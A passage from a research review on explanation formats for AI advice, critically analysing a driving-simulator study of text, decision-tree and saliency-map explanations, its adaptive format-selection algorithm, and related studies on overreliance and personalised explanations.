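Each participant saw only one format, so the study can compare groups but can't show which format is best for an individual or how much matching would help. The evidence about computing experience is also weak. Participants judged their own experience, and some who called themselves inexperienced may have known more than others who claimed experience. Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest using a short competency quiz instead. The 46 experienced participants were also divided among four formats and two videos, which leaves about six in each combination.

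The researchers also used nine outcome measures, varied the video, and collected participants' age, gender, education, computing and video-game experience, learning style, and orientation towards people or things. With so many possible relationships examined, some will look significant by chance, and the article reports no correction for this. The interaction between experience and the tree is three and a half times its standard error, so it would probably remain significant after a correction. The interaction involving the program is only 2.4 times its standard error and might not.

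The study also does not fully separate format from clarity. All four explanations contained the same policy, but each group saw only one version of its format. The tree's advantage over the text might have disappeared if the text had been better organised or the tree badly drawn. The effect of such changes is hard to judge in advance. The researchers expected the simplified text to be easier to understand, but it did not measurably improve predictions.

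The size of the policy also matters. A tree with seven tests fits comfortably on a screen. A policy with several hundred would give a reader far more branches to search, but its text and program versions would be longer too, so we can't tell from this experiment which format would become hardest to use. The participants also had only about twenty minutes with an unfamiliar system and nothing at stake if the car crashed. Tambwekar and Gombolay point out that people might grow to prefer a format they first disliked after getting used to it, and propose testing this over several days. Such an experiment would also show whether inexperienced people gain more from the tree after practice reading one.

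## How did people fare with each format when a driving assistant was sometimes wrong?

Passengers can use an explanation to predict what a car will do next, and they may also need one to decide whether to follow its advice. Silva and colleagues studied that decision in their driving simulator, where the assistant gives bad advice at almost one junction in three. They first published the study at a conference on human–robot interaction in March 2024.

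### A city with an unreliable guide

The simulated city is a seven-by-seven grid. The participant chooses a direction at each junction, and the car does the driving. A small map shows the car's position, its heading and the destination, but not the construction sites and crashes that block some of the roads. These roadblocks leave only one best route. A wrong turn leads either to a roadblock, where the car has to turn round, or onto a much slower route. The start, the destination and the roadblocks changed for every task, so participants couldn't memorise a route and had good reason to listen to the assistant.

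The assistant has the locations of the roadblocks, and a search algorithm finds the shortest route. About 70% of the time the assistant recommends the next step along that route; otherwise it recommends the opposite direction. Straight ahead has no opposite, so when that is the best move, the simulator closes either left or right and the assistant recommends the side still open. A participant who recognises bad advice can therefore, in principle, always work out the right move.

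Users can judge whether the advice is good from its explanation. Good advice comes with a reason about the shortest route or an obstacle. For example, the assistant suggests turning right because "we will hit a pile-up if we continue straight". Bad advice comes with an irrelevant reason, as in "I think we should continue straight because it didn't rain last night." Other such reasons involve the radio, rush hour and the president's motorcade. In a decision tree, the irrelevant test is on the highlighted path. In a feature-importance map, the only sign of bad advice is a highlight on the sky.

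The researchers taught participants in advance that the assistant was malfunctioning if it considered "external factors" such as the weather, and that they should then do the opposite of what it recommended. They also showed participants an example of a bad explanation in each format. The briefing left out the motorcade, but participants could learn about it during practice.

### What happened with each format

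Thirty people, with an average age of 23.8, did two practice tasks and then nine test tasks, three with each format. Each task used one format, and the next task used a different one. Five people followed each of the six possible orders of the formats. After the last task, participants ranked the formats on five questions.

| Measure | Overall test | Differences between formats |
|---|---|---|
| Preference ranking | F(2, 84) = 35.1, p < 0.001 | Language above maps, and maps above trees (each p < 0.001) |
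| Inappropriate compliance | χ²(2) = 12.23, p = 0.002 | Lower with language than with maps (p = 0.002) |
| Time taken | χ²(2) = 24.47, p < 0.001 | Longer with trees than with language or maps (each p < 0.001) |
| Consecutive mistakes | F(2, 74) = 8.03, p < 0.001 | Fewer with trees than with language (p = 0.001) or maps (p < 0.001) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the formats were equal. All four results are unlikely to be due to chance.

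Silva and colleagues call language the "gold standard" for this task because it did well on both preference and inappropriate compliance. Its lead in performance is narrower than that name suggests. The only significant difference in inappropriate compliance was between language and maps, although they write in their introduction that language led to fewer mistakes than the other formats. Trees may have been just as good as language for catching bad advice.

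It's also unclear whether language helped people tell good advice from bad or just made them more suspicious, because the researchers recorded total mistakes but don't report how the three formats compared on that measure. They do report a test of "correct non-compliance", but its statistics are identical to those for inappropriate compliance, as they would be if it measured the share of bad advice that people rejected, which is 100% minus the share they followed.

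The study also didn't include a condition with advice and no explanation, so although we can use it to rank the three formats, we can't tell whether any of them was better than no explanation.

### Why trees led to fewer repeated mistakes

A consecutive mistake is one that immediately follows another. After a wrong turn into a roadblock, the car returns to the same junction and the participant has to choose again, so some consecutive mistakes happen at the same junction. Silva and colleagues suggest that trees help participants see why the last decision was wrong and correct their understanding of how the assistant works.

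That is plausible, since a tree lists the tests one by one, so the participant can go back to the one that should have raised suspicion. But people also spent longer on trees, and slowing down after a mistake might help with any format. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

The researchers divided consecutive mistakes by total mistakes, so a low rate shows that mistakes rarely came in a row, but there could still have been many of them. Suppose someone makes four mistakes with language and eight with trees, and two are consecutive in each case. The rate is 50% for language and 25% for trees, even though this person made twice as many mistakes with trees.

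Silva and colleagues see a similarity between their result and that of an earlier experiment by Tambwekar and Gombolay, in which people predicted a car's behaviour best with a tree. The two results are loosely comparable at most, because Silva's experiment instead asked people to spot a bad reason and, after a mistake, to avoid making another. Tambwekar draws this distinction in his dissertation, which also includes the 30-person study. For explanations meant to help people identify faulty advice, he measures performance by inappropriate compliance. For those meant to help people do a task on their own, he proposes a test afterwards. A format could do best on one of these measures and only moderately well on the other.

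### Did people do best with their favourite format?

Silva and colleagues grouped participants by favourite format and found no significant differences in performance between the groups. People who favoured maps, for example, did not do best with maps.

This is evidence against letting people's preferences decide the format when the aim is to catch bad advice. If someone asks for maps and that request doesn't predict their performance, the best guess is that they will do better with language, as people did on average. The finding is also one reason the adaptive system that the researchers later tested in the same city tracks mistakes as well as preferences.

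People may still differ in which format helps them perform best. One person might do best with trees and another with language without either of them knowing it. A system would then need something better than stated preference to tell which format works best for each person.

The finding is also weak evidence that preference and performance are unrelated. So many participants preferred language that the groups favouring maps and trees were probably small, and the study could easily have missed a moderate tendency to do better with one's favourite format. Most participants were also university students. Because they are similar in age and education, they may differ less in how they read a flowchart than the public does, so the study could have missed differences that matter elsewhere.

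The published statistics provide limited evidence of how much individuals varied. The test for inappropriate compliance ranks the three formats for each person and measures how closely those rankings agree. With 30 people and three formats, the statistic would be 60 if everyone had the same ranking. It was 12.23, about 20% of that maximum, compared with 41% for time taken. So participants agreed only weakly on which format led them to accept the least bad advice. Either real differences between people or noisy scores would produce this pattern.

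### A closer look at 17 participants

An earlier workshop paper, *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study* (Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay, 2023), looks more closely at individuals, with 17 people in the same simulated city. As in the later paper, people on average ranked language above maps and maps above trees (F(2, 45) = 27.99, p < 0.001), and they accepted less bad advice with language than with maps (p < 0.01).

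About 20% of participants, which would be three or four people, went against the pattern and ranked trees above maps. Tambwekar and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations need to be personalised. But this is a difference in preference between two formats that were both less popular than language. A designer who planned to show everyone language could ignore it, unless some of these people also ranked trees first.

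Participants ranked the formats by how fast and easy they were to use, as well as by how much they liked them. Someone who enjoyed trees but found them slow would therefore have given them a lower overall rank.

The individual results on inappropriate compliance matter more for matching formats to users, but the paper describes them inconsistently. In the results section, "over a quarter" of participants did best with a format other than language. These are participants 13 to 17, or five people (29%). In the discussion, "over a quarter" did equally well or better without language, but these are participants 10 to 17, or eight people (47%). The two passages agree if participants 10 to 12 did equally well with language and another format. In that case, nine people did best with language, three did equally well with both, and five did better with another format.

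Even the results of the five may be due to luck. If everyone really accepted 20% of bad advice with language and 30% with maps, and saw eight bad recommendations with each format, about 22% of people would still do better with maps by chance, and another 21% would tie.

So the paper's conclusion that personalisation is "crucial" goes further than its evidence. Five people did better without language, which is a reason to look for a crossover interaction but not enough to establish one.

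The 17 people also appear to be early participants in the 30-person study. The paper calls its results preliminary and describes data collection as unfinished, and the tasks, formats and warning signs match those in the later publication. Tambwekar's dissertation has no separate chapter on a 17-person study. If the groups overlap, the agreement between the two publications is not a replication.

### Was the warning sign easier to spot in a sentence?

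Language's advantage over maps may have come from how the researchers wrote and drew the explanations. They made all of them by hand and decided what a bad one would look like in each format. To spot a bad sentence, people had to notice a word like "radio" or "rain" with little else to read, but to spot a bad map, they had to notice a highlight on the sky among many other coloured patches and outlines. If they missed the highlight, they would accept more bad advice with maps, though a bolder highlight might have fixed that.

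Another advantage of the sentences was that there were only six, so participants could recognise one from a previous junction without having to understand it. A few participants mentioned that memorising the correct explanations was easier than applying the rule, particularly with language.

Silva and colleagues changed the explanations to address this problem before their next study. They increased the number of possible sentences to 47, made the tree larger and varied the colours and brightness of the maps. In a pilot with 12 new people, nobody managed to memorise the correct explanations, and the results did not differ significantly from before. That is mildly reassuring, but such a small pilot could miss a fairly large change.

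An experiment with mazes shows how much it can matter whether an error is easy to see. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and others got the same route as a list of moves such as "left, left, up". People accepted fewer wrong answers with the drawn route, in both medium and hard mazes. The written list was no better than no explanation.

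Here a picture beat text, the reverse of the driving result. This comparison of formats is also cleaner, because the picture and the list contained the same route. Vasconcelos and colleagues' explanation is that people check an AI's answer when checking takes little effort compared with doing the task themselves, and that it's easier to see a line cross a wall than to trace a list of moves through a maze.

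The researchers then kept the drawn route and made its errors more obvious. In one version, the line turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the AI's wrong answers. The test was small and exploratory, but in it, a change within a single format was enough to stop people from accepting wrong answers. Comparing one version of a map with one version of a sentence therefore can't show which format is better in general.

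Language's win in this simulated city is a reason to prefer it only if real errors are as easy to spot in a sentence as these were. The simulator reversed the direction on purpose and the researchers then added a silly reason, so the sentences did not faithfully explain what went wrong. A real assistant with a faulty route planner might produce a sensible sentence about roadworks that do not exist.

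### When nobody knows what an error looks like

Participants also knew what to look for, which users of a real system often don't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image models to rely on irrelevant signals and tested whether three types of explanation could reveal this. The explanations were ineffective when users did not already know the signal, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Methods that highlight important features could also make a model appear to rely on an irrelevant signal when it did not. A driver who saw the sky highlighted could therefore reject good advice.

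When people haven't been taught a sign that the advice is wrong, text explanations can make bad advice harder to catch. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge chest X-rays with help from an AI. The AI was right 70% of the time, about as often as the driving assistant. Each participant saw 20 cases with a text explanation and 20 with a saliency map, among other conditions. A trained model generated the explanations, and participants had no agreed sign for recognizing when the AI's advice was wrong.

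As in the driving study, people liked text better than maps. They also thought the AI with text was more accurate, although accuracy was the same in every condition. But when the advice was wrong, they made the right judgement 6.2 percentage points less often with text than with maps (p < 0.05). When right and wrong advice were counted together, the formats did not differ significantly. Kayser and colleagues suggest that people may trust text too much because it sounds assertive and human.

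The warning sign may not fully explain the reversal, because the two studies differ in many other ways. For example, clinicians were looking for disease in an image, while students were choosing a road. Two other experiments also give reason to doubt that text generally helps people catch errors. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from a language model made people rely on an AI more, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), text explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% but showed no sign of helping people distinguish right advice from wrong. Both experiments compared text with no explanation, so they can't show whether a map or a tree would have done better.

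Text can help people catch errors in some tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people rejected an AI's wrong answer and found the right one. With text explanations, they did so 47.5% of the time on verbal logic questions, more often than with any other kind of help tested. On visual puzzles, the rate with text was only 16.2%, the lowest of any kind of help, though the differences there could be due to chance (p = 0.055).

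Text may have worked better for logic because readers can compare a verbal argument with the question step by step. Participants in the simulated city couldn't check explanations this way because they couldn't see whether there was a pile-up ahead. They had to rely on the rule the researchers had taught them.

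## Can a system choose the format for each person, and does that help?

People in the simulated city did not do best with their favourite format, so a system that gave them what they liked could leave them accepting bad advice. Silva and colleagues therefore built an assistant that tracks each person's preferences and mistakes, and weighs both at every junction.

### Turning bad experiences into probabilities

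After each junction, the assistant updates two tallies for the format it has just shown. The performance tally records whether the person took the best route. The preference tally records whether they said they would like to see that format again.

The same formula then converts each tally into a set of probabilities, one for each format. Negative experiences largely drive the result, because pilot studies suggested that they were rarer and more meaningful than positive ones. For a format f,

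$$v_f = -\frac{1}{k}\; n_f^{-}\,\frac{n_f}{n_f^{+}}, \qquad d_f = \frac{e^{v_f}}{\sum_g e^{v_g}}$$

Here n is the number of times the person has seen the format, n⁻ and n⁺ are the numbers of negative and positive experiences with it, and k is the number of formats with at least one negative experience. The left-hand formula gives a format a lower score the worse the person's experiences with it have been. The right-hand formula, a softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

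Suppose a passenger has seen each format ten times and said "no" to language twice, to maps five times and to trees eight times. All three formats have at least one "no", so k is 3.

| Format | No | Yes | n⁻ × n / n⁺ | Score v | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 2 | 8 | 2.5 | −0.83 | 0.92 |
| Maps | 5 | 5 | 10 | −3.33 | 0.08 |
| Trees | 8 | 2 | 40 | −13.33 | 0.000003 |

The assistant then picks a format at random, using these probabilities. If preference alone determined the format, a passenger who approved of trees two times in ten would almost never see one again.

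The formula depends on the number of experiences with each format as well as the share that were bad. If the passenger had seen each format twenty times and said "no" in the same proportions, the probability of language would rise from 0.92 to 0.99, which is sensible because there is more evidence. But a format that the assistant shows often also collects more bad experiences, which can lead to odd choices. Suppose only two formats are available, and language has gone badly in 4 of 40 showings and maps in 1 of 4. Language has a much better record, but the formula gives maps a probability of 0.83. This makes the assistant return to formats it has neglected, though it might return to a poor one. If every experience with a format has been bad, n⁺ is zero and the formula breaks down, so any implementation needs a rule for that case.

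The performance tally has a different weakness. It counts every wrong turn against the format on the screen, though some wrong turns have little to do with the explanation. Silva and colleagues noticed that participants often recognised bad advice and followed it anyway. For example, if the destination was just to the left but roadworks blocked the way, they might turn left in the hope that this time it would work.

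### Predicting the next mistake

The two sets of probabilities can point to different formats, so the assistant mixes them:

$$d_B = \lambda\, d_P + (1-\lambda)\, d_T$$

The preference probabilities are d_P, the performance probabilities are d_T, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. λ should be high when the passenger seems likely to choose the right road anyway, because showing a favourite format then carries little risk. If a mistake seems likely, λ should be low so that the assistant shows the format that has helped this passenger most.

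To estimate the risk, the assistant uses a neural network that predicts which way the passenger will go. Its inputs include the car's position and heading, the destination and the nearest roadblock. Silva and colleagues trained it on data from their pilot studies and from the earlier 30-person study. The network has a personal embedding for each passenger, a short list of numbers that represents how their choices differ from other people's. A second embedding does the same for each navigation task. While someone is driving, the main network stays fixed and only the embeddings change, so the model can adjust to a new person from a few choices.

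The network gives a probability for each direction. If the most likely direction is also the best one, λ equals its probability. Otherwise, λ is 1 minus that probability. (The paper writes "argmax", which would normally mean the direction itself, but the description only makes sense if it means the probability.)

Suppose the passenger from the example makes the fewest mistakes with trees, and the performance probabilities are 0.3 for language, 0.1 for maps and 0.6 for trees. λ is 0.9 if the network assigns a 90% probability to the passenger choosing the right road, and 0.1 if it assigns that probability to a particular wrong turn.

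| Format | Preference | Performance | Mixed, λ = 0.9 | Mixed, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.92 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Maps | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Trees | 0.00 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.54 |

So the passenger usually sees a sentence at an easy junction. At a risky junction, they see a tree slightly more than half the time, even though they rejected trees eight times out of ten.

The rule works less well when the network is unsure. If the network gives the three directions probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, λ is 0.4 when the first direction is the best one and 0.6 when it is wrong. The assistant therefore gives more weight to preference when it predicts a mistake than when it doesn't. Always setting λ to the probability of the best direction would avoid this.

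### Five strategies and sixty people

Silva and colleagues tested the balanced strategy on 60 new people, again mostly students, with an average age of about 25. They compared it with four others:

- choosing a format at random
- using only the preference probabilities
- using only the performance probabilities
- showing language every time, which had done best in the earlier study

Each participant tried the balanced strategy and one of the others. They first drove one training task and two calibration tasks with all three formats, which gave the assistant its first data on each participant. Then they drove three tasks with each strategy, and half of the participants started with the balanced one. After each set of three tasks, they described in their own words how well the assistant had respected their preferences.

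The table gives the results for the balanced strategy against each alternative. "Extra steps" are steps beyond the shortest route.

| Balanced strategy against | People | Bad advice accepted | Extra steps | Approval during the drive | Preference afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12 | Less (p = 0.033) | No clear difference (p = 0.153) | No clear difference (p = 0.317) | Higher (p = 0.036) |
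| Preference only | 12 | Less (p = 0.018) | Fewer (p = 0.038) | Lower (p = 0.020) | No clear difference (p = 0.117) |
| Performance only | 24 | No clear difference (p = 0.146) | No clear difference (p = 0.314) | No clear difference (p = 0.108) | No clear difference (p = 0.959) |
| Language only | 12 | No clear difference (p = 0.869) | No clear difference (p = 0.377) | No clear difference (p = 0.206) | No clear difference (p = 0.825) |

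The balanced strategy was better at helping people reject bad advice than choosing formats at random or by preference alone. People also took more direct routes with it than when the assistant considered only their preferences.

During the drive, people more often said they wanted to see a format again when the assistant followed only their preferences than when it used the balanced strategy. Afterwards, though, they seemed to think the balanced strategy had respected their preferences better, although this difference could be due to chance. Silva and colleagues suggest that people cared most about getting to the destination, so a passenger who kept seeing decision trees after asking not to didn't blame the assistant as long as the drive was going well. If so, a satisfaction survey taken afterwards partly measures success at the task, and designers should be careful about using it to judge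 the format.

### How strong are the wins?

The p-values in the table are all fairly close to the usual cut-off of 0.05. The researchers ran 20 tests, including those on the time people took, which never differed significantly. If the strategies were all equally good, about one test would come out significant by chance. Five were significant, which is more than chance would usually produce, but none would remain so after a strict correction for 20 tests.

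The published statistics are also consistent with one-sided tests for everything in the table except approval. A one-sided test checks only for a difference in the predicted direction, and if the difference is in that direction, the p-value is half that of a two-sided test. Researchers can defend this if they made the prediction in advance. But with two-sided tests, only one of the four results in favour of the balanced strategy would still have a p-value below 0.05, the finding that people accepted less bad advice than with preference-only choice (p ≈ 0.036). The other three p-values would be between 0.06 and 0.08.

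The same statistics show that the preference results depend on few people. They are consistent with six people favouring the balanced strategy over random choice, one favouring random choice and five having no preference. In the comparison with preference-only choice, the split would be four to one in favour of the balanced strategy.

Random choice has a more basic problem as a comparison. It shows language only a third of the time, and language was the best format on average for spotting bad advice. Any strategy that shifts towards language should therefore beat it, even if language is best for every single person. To show that people benefited from getting different formats, we would need to know which formats the balanced strategy gave to whom, and whether the people who got more trees did better with trees. Preference-only choice is a better comparison because a designer might actually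 build it. Its loss to the balanced strategy suggests that following people's wishes alone can do harm, but it isn't evidence that matching beats giving everyone the same good format.

### No gain over language for everyone

Silva and colleagues found no gain on any measure from matching the format to each person rather than always explaining in language. This comparison matters most to the case for matching.

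Silva and colleagues read this result favourably and conclude that the balanced strategy "will not under-perform" the best format in a new domain. Language was the best format in this city, but a designer in a new setting won't usually know which format is best. If the balanced strategy does as well as the best format, the designer doesn't need to run a study to find out which one that is. The strategy could also help people who can't use the format that is usually best, such as someone who can't read the language of the sentences and needs maps.

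The data can't support a claim that strong. Only 12 people compared the balanced strategy with language, so failing to find a difference doesn't show that there isn't one. If the difference between a person's two rates of accepting bad advice has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval with 12 people would extend about 13 points on either side of the average. The balanced strategy could lead people to accept 10 points more bad advice than language does, and a study of this size would probably miss it. To show that two strategies are practically equal, researchers usually decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then test whether the whole interval falls inside that limit. With a limit of 5 points, this would take at least 64 people in this one comparison.

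Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their groups were small. They calculated that they would need more than 60 people to detect the difference in preference between the balanced and preference-only strategies, and more than 240 for the study as a whole.

The results lean slightly towards language. The one-sided p-value of 0.869 means that the difference went against the prediction, so people accepted bad advice somewhat less often when they saw only sentences. Among those who had a preference afterwards, the statistics are consistent with four preferring language and two preferring the balanced strategy. The results on extra steps slightly favoured the balanced strategy. All of these differences could easily be due to chance, but they don't suggest that a larger study would find a benefit from the balanced strategy.

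The balanced strategy also relied on a prior study. Silva and colleagues trained its prediction network partly on data from the 30-person study that had identified language as the best format. In a new domain, a designer would need similar data before the network could set λ.

The performance-only strategy avoids that drawback because it needs only a tally of mistakes. It also did about as well as the balanced strategy in the largest of the four comparisons. Among those who had a preference, the statistics are consistent with seven people preferring the performance-only strategy and two preferring the balanced one. So there is no evidence that the network, the embeddings and the preference tally added anything. With 24 people, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but a designer trying this approach would have good reason to start with the simpler version.

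Adaptation could still be useful when nobody knows the best format and a study is too expensive. A strategy that learns from users' mistakes should do better than picking a format blindly and keeping it. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't require people to differ. A system could pool the mistakes of all its users, find the format that works best overall and then stop adapting. It would also learn faster than one that adapts to each person separately, because it would have everyone's data.

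### Someone has to know the right answer

The balanced strategy requires knowing the best turn at every junction. It uses this information before the decision to judge whether the passenger is about to make a mistake, and afterward to count mistakes.

In the simulator, the assistant always had access to the best turn and gave bad advice only because it was designed to. A real assistant with that information would simply recommend the best turn. Silva and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that the right answers could come from an outside source such as GPS navigation.

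Part of the method would work in some settings. A hospital may learn the correct diagnosis a few weeks after a scan, so a system could then count the radiologist's mistakes with each format, but it couldn't set λ at the time of the reading. Alternatively, a radiologist could practice on old cases with known diagnoses, and the system could use the results to pick a format for new cases. This assumes that the same format works best for practice cases and real ones.

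Preference is much easier to track, because the person can supply the answer. *Parametric User Abstractions for Controllable and Adaptive Explanation in Human–Robot Interaction* (Halilovic, Hasic and Krivic, 2026) proposes a robot librarian that learns how each visitor likes explanations, for instance as text alone or with pictures. For each choice, the robot keeps two counts, α for approval and β for disapproval, and estimates the preference as α / (α + β). If both counts start at 1, seven approvals and three disapprovals give 8/12, or about 0.67. Because the counts also show how much evidence there is, the robot can treat two approvals out of three differently from twenty out of thirty. The proposal is conceptual and has not been tested on users. The robot would also learn only what visitors like, and in the driving study people accepted more bad advice when explanations were matched to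 their preferences.

### When there is something to learn

An adaptive system can help only if different people or situations call for different things. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, tested such a system with and without these differences. The system, Modiste, chooses what kind of help to give, such as a model's prediction, other people's answers or nothing at all, rather than which explanation format to use. But like a system that chooses formats, it has to learn about a new person from a few dozen decisions.

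The more successful version of Modiste finds the questions most similar to the current one that the person has already answered, and calculates how often the person was wrong with each kind of help. It then picks the kind with the lowest error rate, with some allowance for trying kinds it has little data on. The choice can therefore depend on the question as well as the person.

Bhatt and colleagues first ran simulations based on the answers of 20 real people. When the best kind of help varied between types of image, Modiste's error rate was 8 percentage points above the ideal, compared with 15 points for a policy that followed the majority of the policies learned for ten other people, and 27 points for always giving the single best kind of help. When all kinds of help were equally good, Modiste gained nothing. When one kind was best throughout, Modiste did better on average than the alternatives,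 but not significantly.

Tests with 80 people gave the same pattern. Thirty of them identified animals in pictures. The researchers made the model's predictions reliable for deer and cats, and other people's answers reliable for horses and frogs. Participants made fewer errors with Modiste's more successful version than with any other strategy (p < 0.001), though only five people used each strategy. The best help depended mainly on the animal rather than the person, so the result is better evidence that a system can learn quickly than that people need different help.

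The other 50 answered questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, with or without answers from a GPT-3.5 language model. This was a more natural test, because the researchers didn't build in any differences. Most people did better with the model's answers. People did better with Modiste than working alone (p < 0.01), but on average no better than when they were always shown the model's answers. Modiste did learn to withhold the answers in some cases, such as when people who were good at mathematics got mathematics questions, because the model was weak in that subject. There would be fewer such cases with a stronger model.

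In both the driving study and this one, adaptation roughly matched the best single option but did not beat it, except where the experimenters had deliberately introduced a difference for it to detect. Like Silva's assistant, Modiste must be given the correct answer immediately after each decision.

### Changing how much people read

Other systems keep the same format and change how much they explain. In *Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork*, Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2023) gave 60 people eight minutes to rescue victims in a simulated disaster area with help from an artificial teammate. The teammate suggested what to do about each obstacle or victim, and explained its suggestions. There were four versions of it, each with 15 people:

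- One varied the amount of explanation at random.
- One gave more explanation when the person seemed to trust it less, judging by how many suggestions they had rejected.
- One gave more when the predicted score fell.
- One gave more when the person's estimated workload fell.

People who had the trust-based or workload-based version trusted the teammate more than those who had the random version. People who had the performance-based version were more satisfied with the explanations, rating them 4.23 on average against 3.74 (p = 0.006). But they scored 19.2 points in the rescue, against 25.0 for those who had the random version (p = 0.025).

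Verhagen and colleagues think reading time is the likely cause. People who were doing badly got the most to read, and the clock kept running while they read. This could become a vicious circle, in which longer explanations put people further behind and so lead to even longer explanations.

Silva's system in the driving study tracked which format worked well for each person, while Verhagen's was built on the assumption that anyone who was struggling needed more explanation. The driving simulator also had no such time limit. An adaptive system can correctly detect that someone is struggling and still respond wrongly. Users may not notice, since the people with the lowest scores in Verhagen's experiment were happier with their explanations than those given random ones.

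*Less or More* (2025), which studied short explanations for very small devices, found a different drawback. Participants preferred explanations that were always there to ones that appeared and disappeared inefficiently. Hiding an explanation saves attention only if the system can tell when someone doesn't need it.

### Adapting to what someone thinks or knows

A system can also fit the content of an explanation to the listener. In *Let people fail!*, Matarese, Rea and colleagues (2024) had people learn to run a simulated nuclear power plant. Participants could ask a computer or a humanoid robot what it would do and why. The advice came from a decision tree, and each spoken explanation mentioned one of the tree's tests, such as whether the water level in the steam generator was too low. The classic version of the assistant picked the most important test it had not yet used, while the adaptive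 version picked the test that separated its suggestion from what the person was about to do.

That seems like a better explanation, because it addresses the person's actual mistake. When people worked with the computer, the adaptive version made them decide faster. But neither version improved their performance when they later ran the plant on their own. The researchers also predicted that adaptive explanations would give people a more accurate understanding of the task, but the results didn't support this.

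People did follow the robot more readily, however. When they asked for a reason and got an adaptive explanation, they followed the robot's differing advice about 65% of the time, compared with 47% for the computer (p = 0.038). This did no harm because the robot's advice was good. If it had been wrong as often as the driving assistant's, the same persuasiveness could have led people to follow bad advice more often.

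Eleven people learned the task with no assistant. While practising, they damaged the plant more often but also took more actions. They scored higher on the final test than three of the four assisted groups. Each group had only 11 people, so the finding needs to be replicated.

A long-term robot companion has another reason to adapt its explanations, because people get tired of hearing what they already know. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that keeps a list of what it has explained to each person. It estimates the chance that the person still remembers each explanation, assuming that this chance falls exponentially over time. If the person probably remembers, a language model shortens the new explanation. So far the researchers have tested the system only on invented conversations, where the best version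 shortened explanations only when the person already had relevant knowledge. They have not yet tested whether it helps people understand the robot better.

*SNAPE-PM* (2025) describes a similar explainer that keeps a running estimate of the listener's attention, expertise and mental load. It uses this estimate to decide whether to repeat a point, add information, or give an example or a comparison. In tests with simulated listeners, its choices varied with the type of listener. Such tests are a sensible first step for checking that a system adapts as its designers intended, but they can't show whether the adaptation helps anyone, because the simulated listeners behave according to the designers' own assumptions.

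All of these systems need time with each person. Silva's participants completed three driving tasks before the comparison began, and Bhatt's made 60 or 100 decisions. *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability* (2026) notes that a robot shared between many classrooms, or one that has only brief check-ins with patients, may never get that much data on anyone. It suggests starting from broad groups, such as age or accessibility needs, and refining the explanations as feedback comes in. A new user would then get a reasonable format from the start, provided that their group predicts which format they will understand.

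## Which traits predict the format that suits a person?

A system has no record of a new user's mistakes with each format, so the designer would have to rely on information the system can collect quickly, such as the person's age, experience or personality. Researchers in this field usually measure personality with the "Big Five" traits: openness (curiosity and interest in new ideas), conscientiousness (self-discipline), extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards unstable emotions). Some also measure need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking.

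Not everyone in the field thinks these traits are worth measuring.

### Two studies in which traits predicted little

In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) asked 149 people to check the work of an AI that flags toxic internet comments. Participants had 20 minutes to check as many of 100 comments as they could. The explanations, generated with LIME, highlighted the ten most influential words in each comment and showed their weights in a bar chart. In one comment, an insult had a weight of 0.829 and no other word had more than 0.03. Participants could correct the AI by changing its verdict or the weight of a word.

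Afterwards they answered 12 questions about how the AI worked, worth up to 15 points. Nimmo and colleagues used regression to find out which traits predicted the score, and only two did:

| Trait | Change in score | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, per year | −0.055 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| Openness, per point on a seven-point scale | −0.472 | 0.210 | 0.026 |

A 60-year-old would score about 1.7 points lower than a 30-year-old with the same personality. The adjusted R² was 0.111, which is the share of the variation in scores that the traits explain after a penalty for the number of traits. Adding gender and experience with AI lowered it to 0.102, because neither helped to predict the score. (The paper prints 0.102 with a minus sign, but its other statistics imply a positive value.) No trait reliably predicted how actively people used the system or how much they trusted it.

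Even the effects of openness and age are doubtful. The personality questionnaire had only two questions per trait, and Nimmo and colleagues warn that it measures openness poorly. As for age, some of the 12 questions were about the interface, such as how to add a word or adjust a weight, so older participants may have had more trouble with the software than with the explanations.

Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be "more similar to each other than different", and ask whether personalisation is a "rabbit hole". They suspect that researchers keep studying traits partly because the data are easy to collect. They also found almost no correlation (0.014) between participants' ratings of their own understanding and their actual scores, which is a problem for any system that simply asks people whether they understood.

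Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025), in *Explain it Like I'm Me*, checked these findings with better measures. Their study also had 149 participants, who took a 44-question personality test and a ten-question test of AI knowledge. Participants read 1994 census data about eight people and predicted whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. They then judged the same people again with a model's prediction and a SHAP chart, which showed how much each fact had pushed the prediction up or down. The model was right about four of the eight.

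This design let the researchers measure how the AI changed each participant's answers and confidence. They began with linear models, in which every extra point on a trait has the same effect, and found almost no relationships. The clearest was that confidence in the AI was 0.1 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 6, for each extra correct answer on the AI knowledge test.

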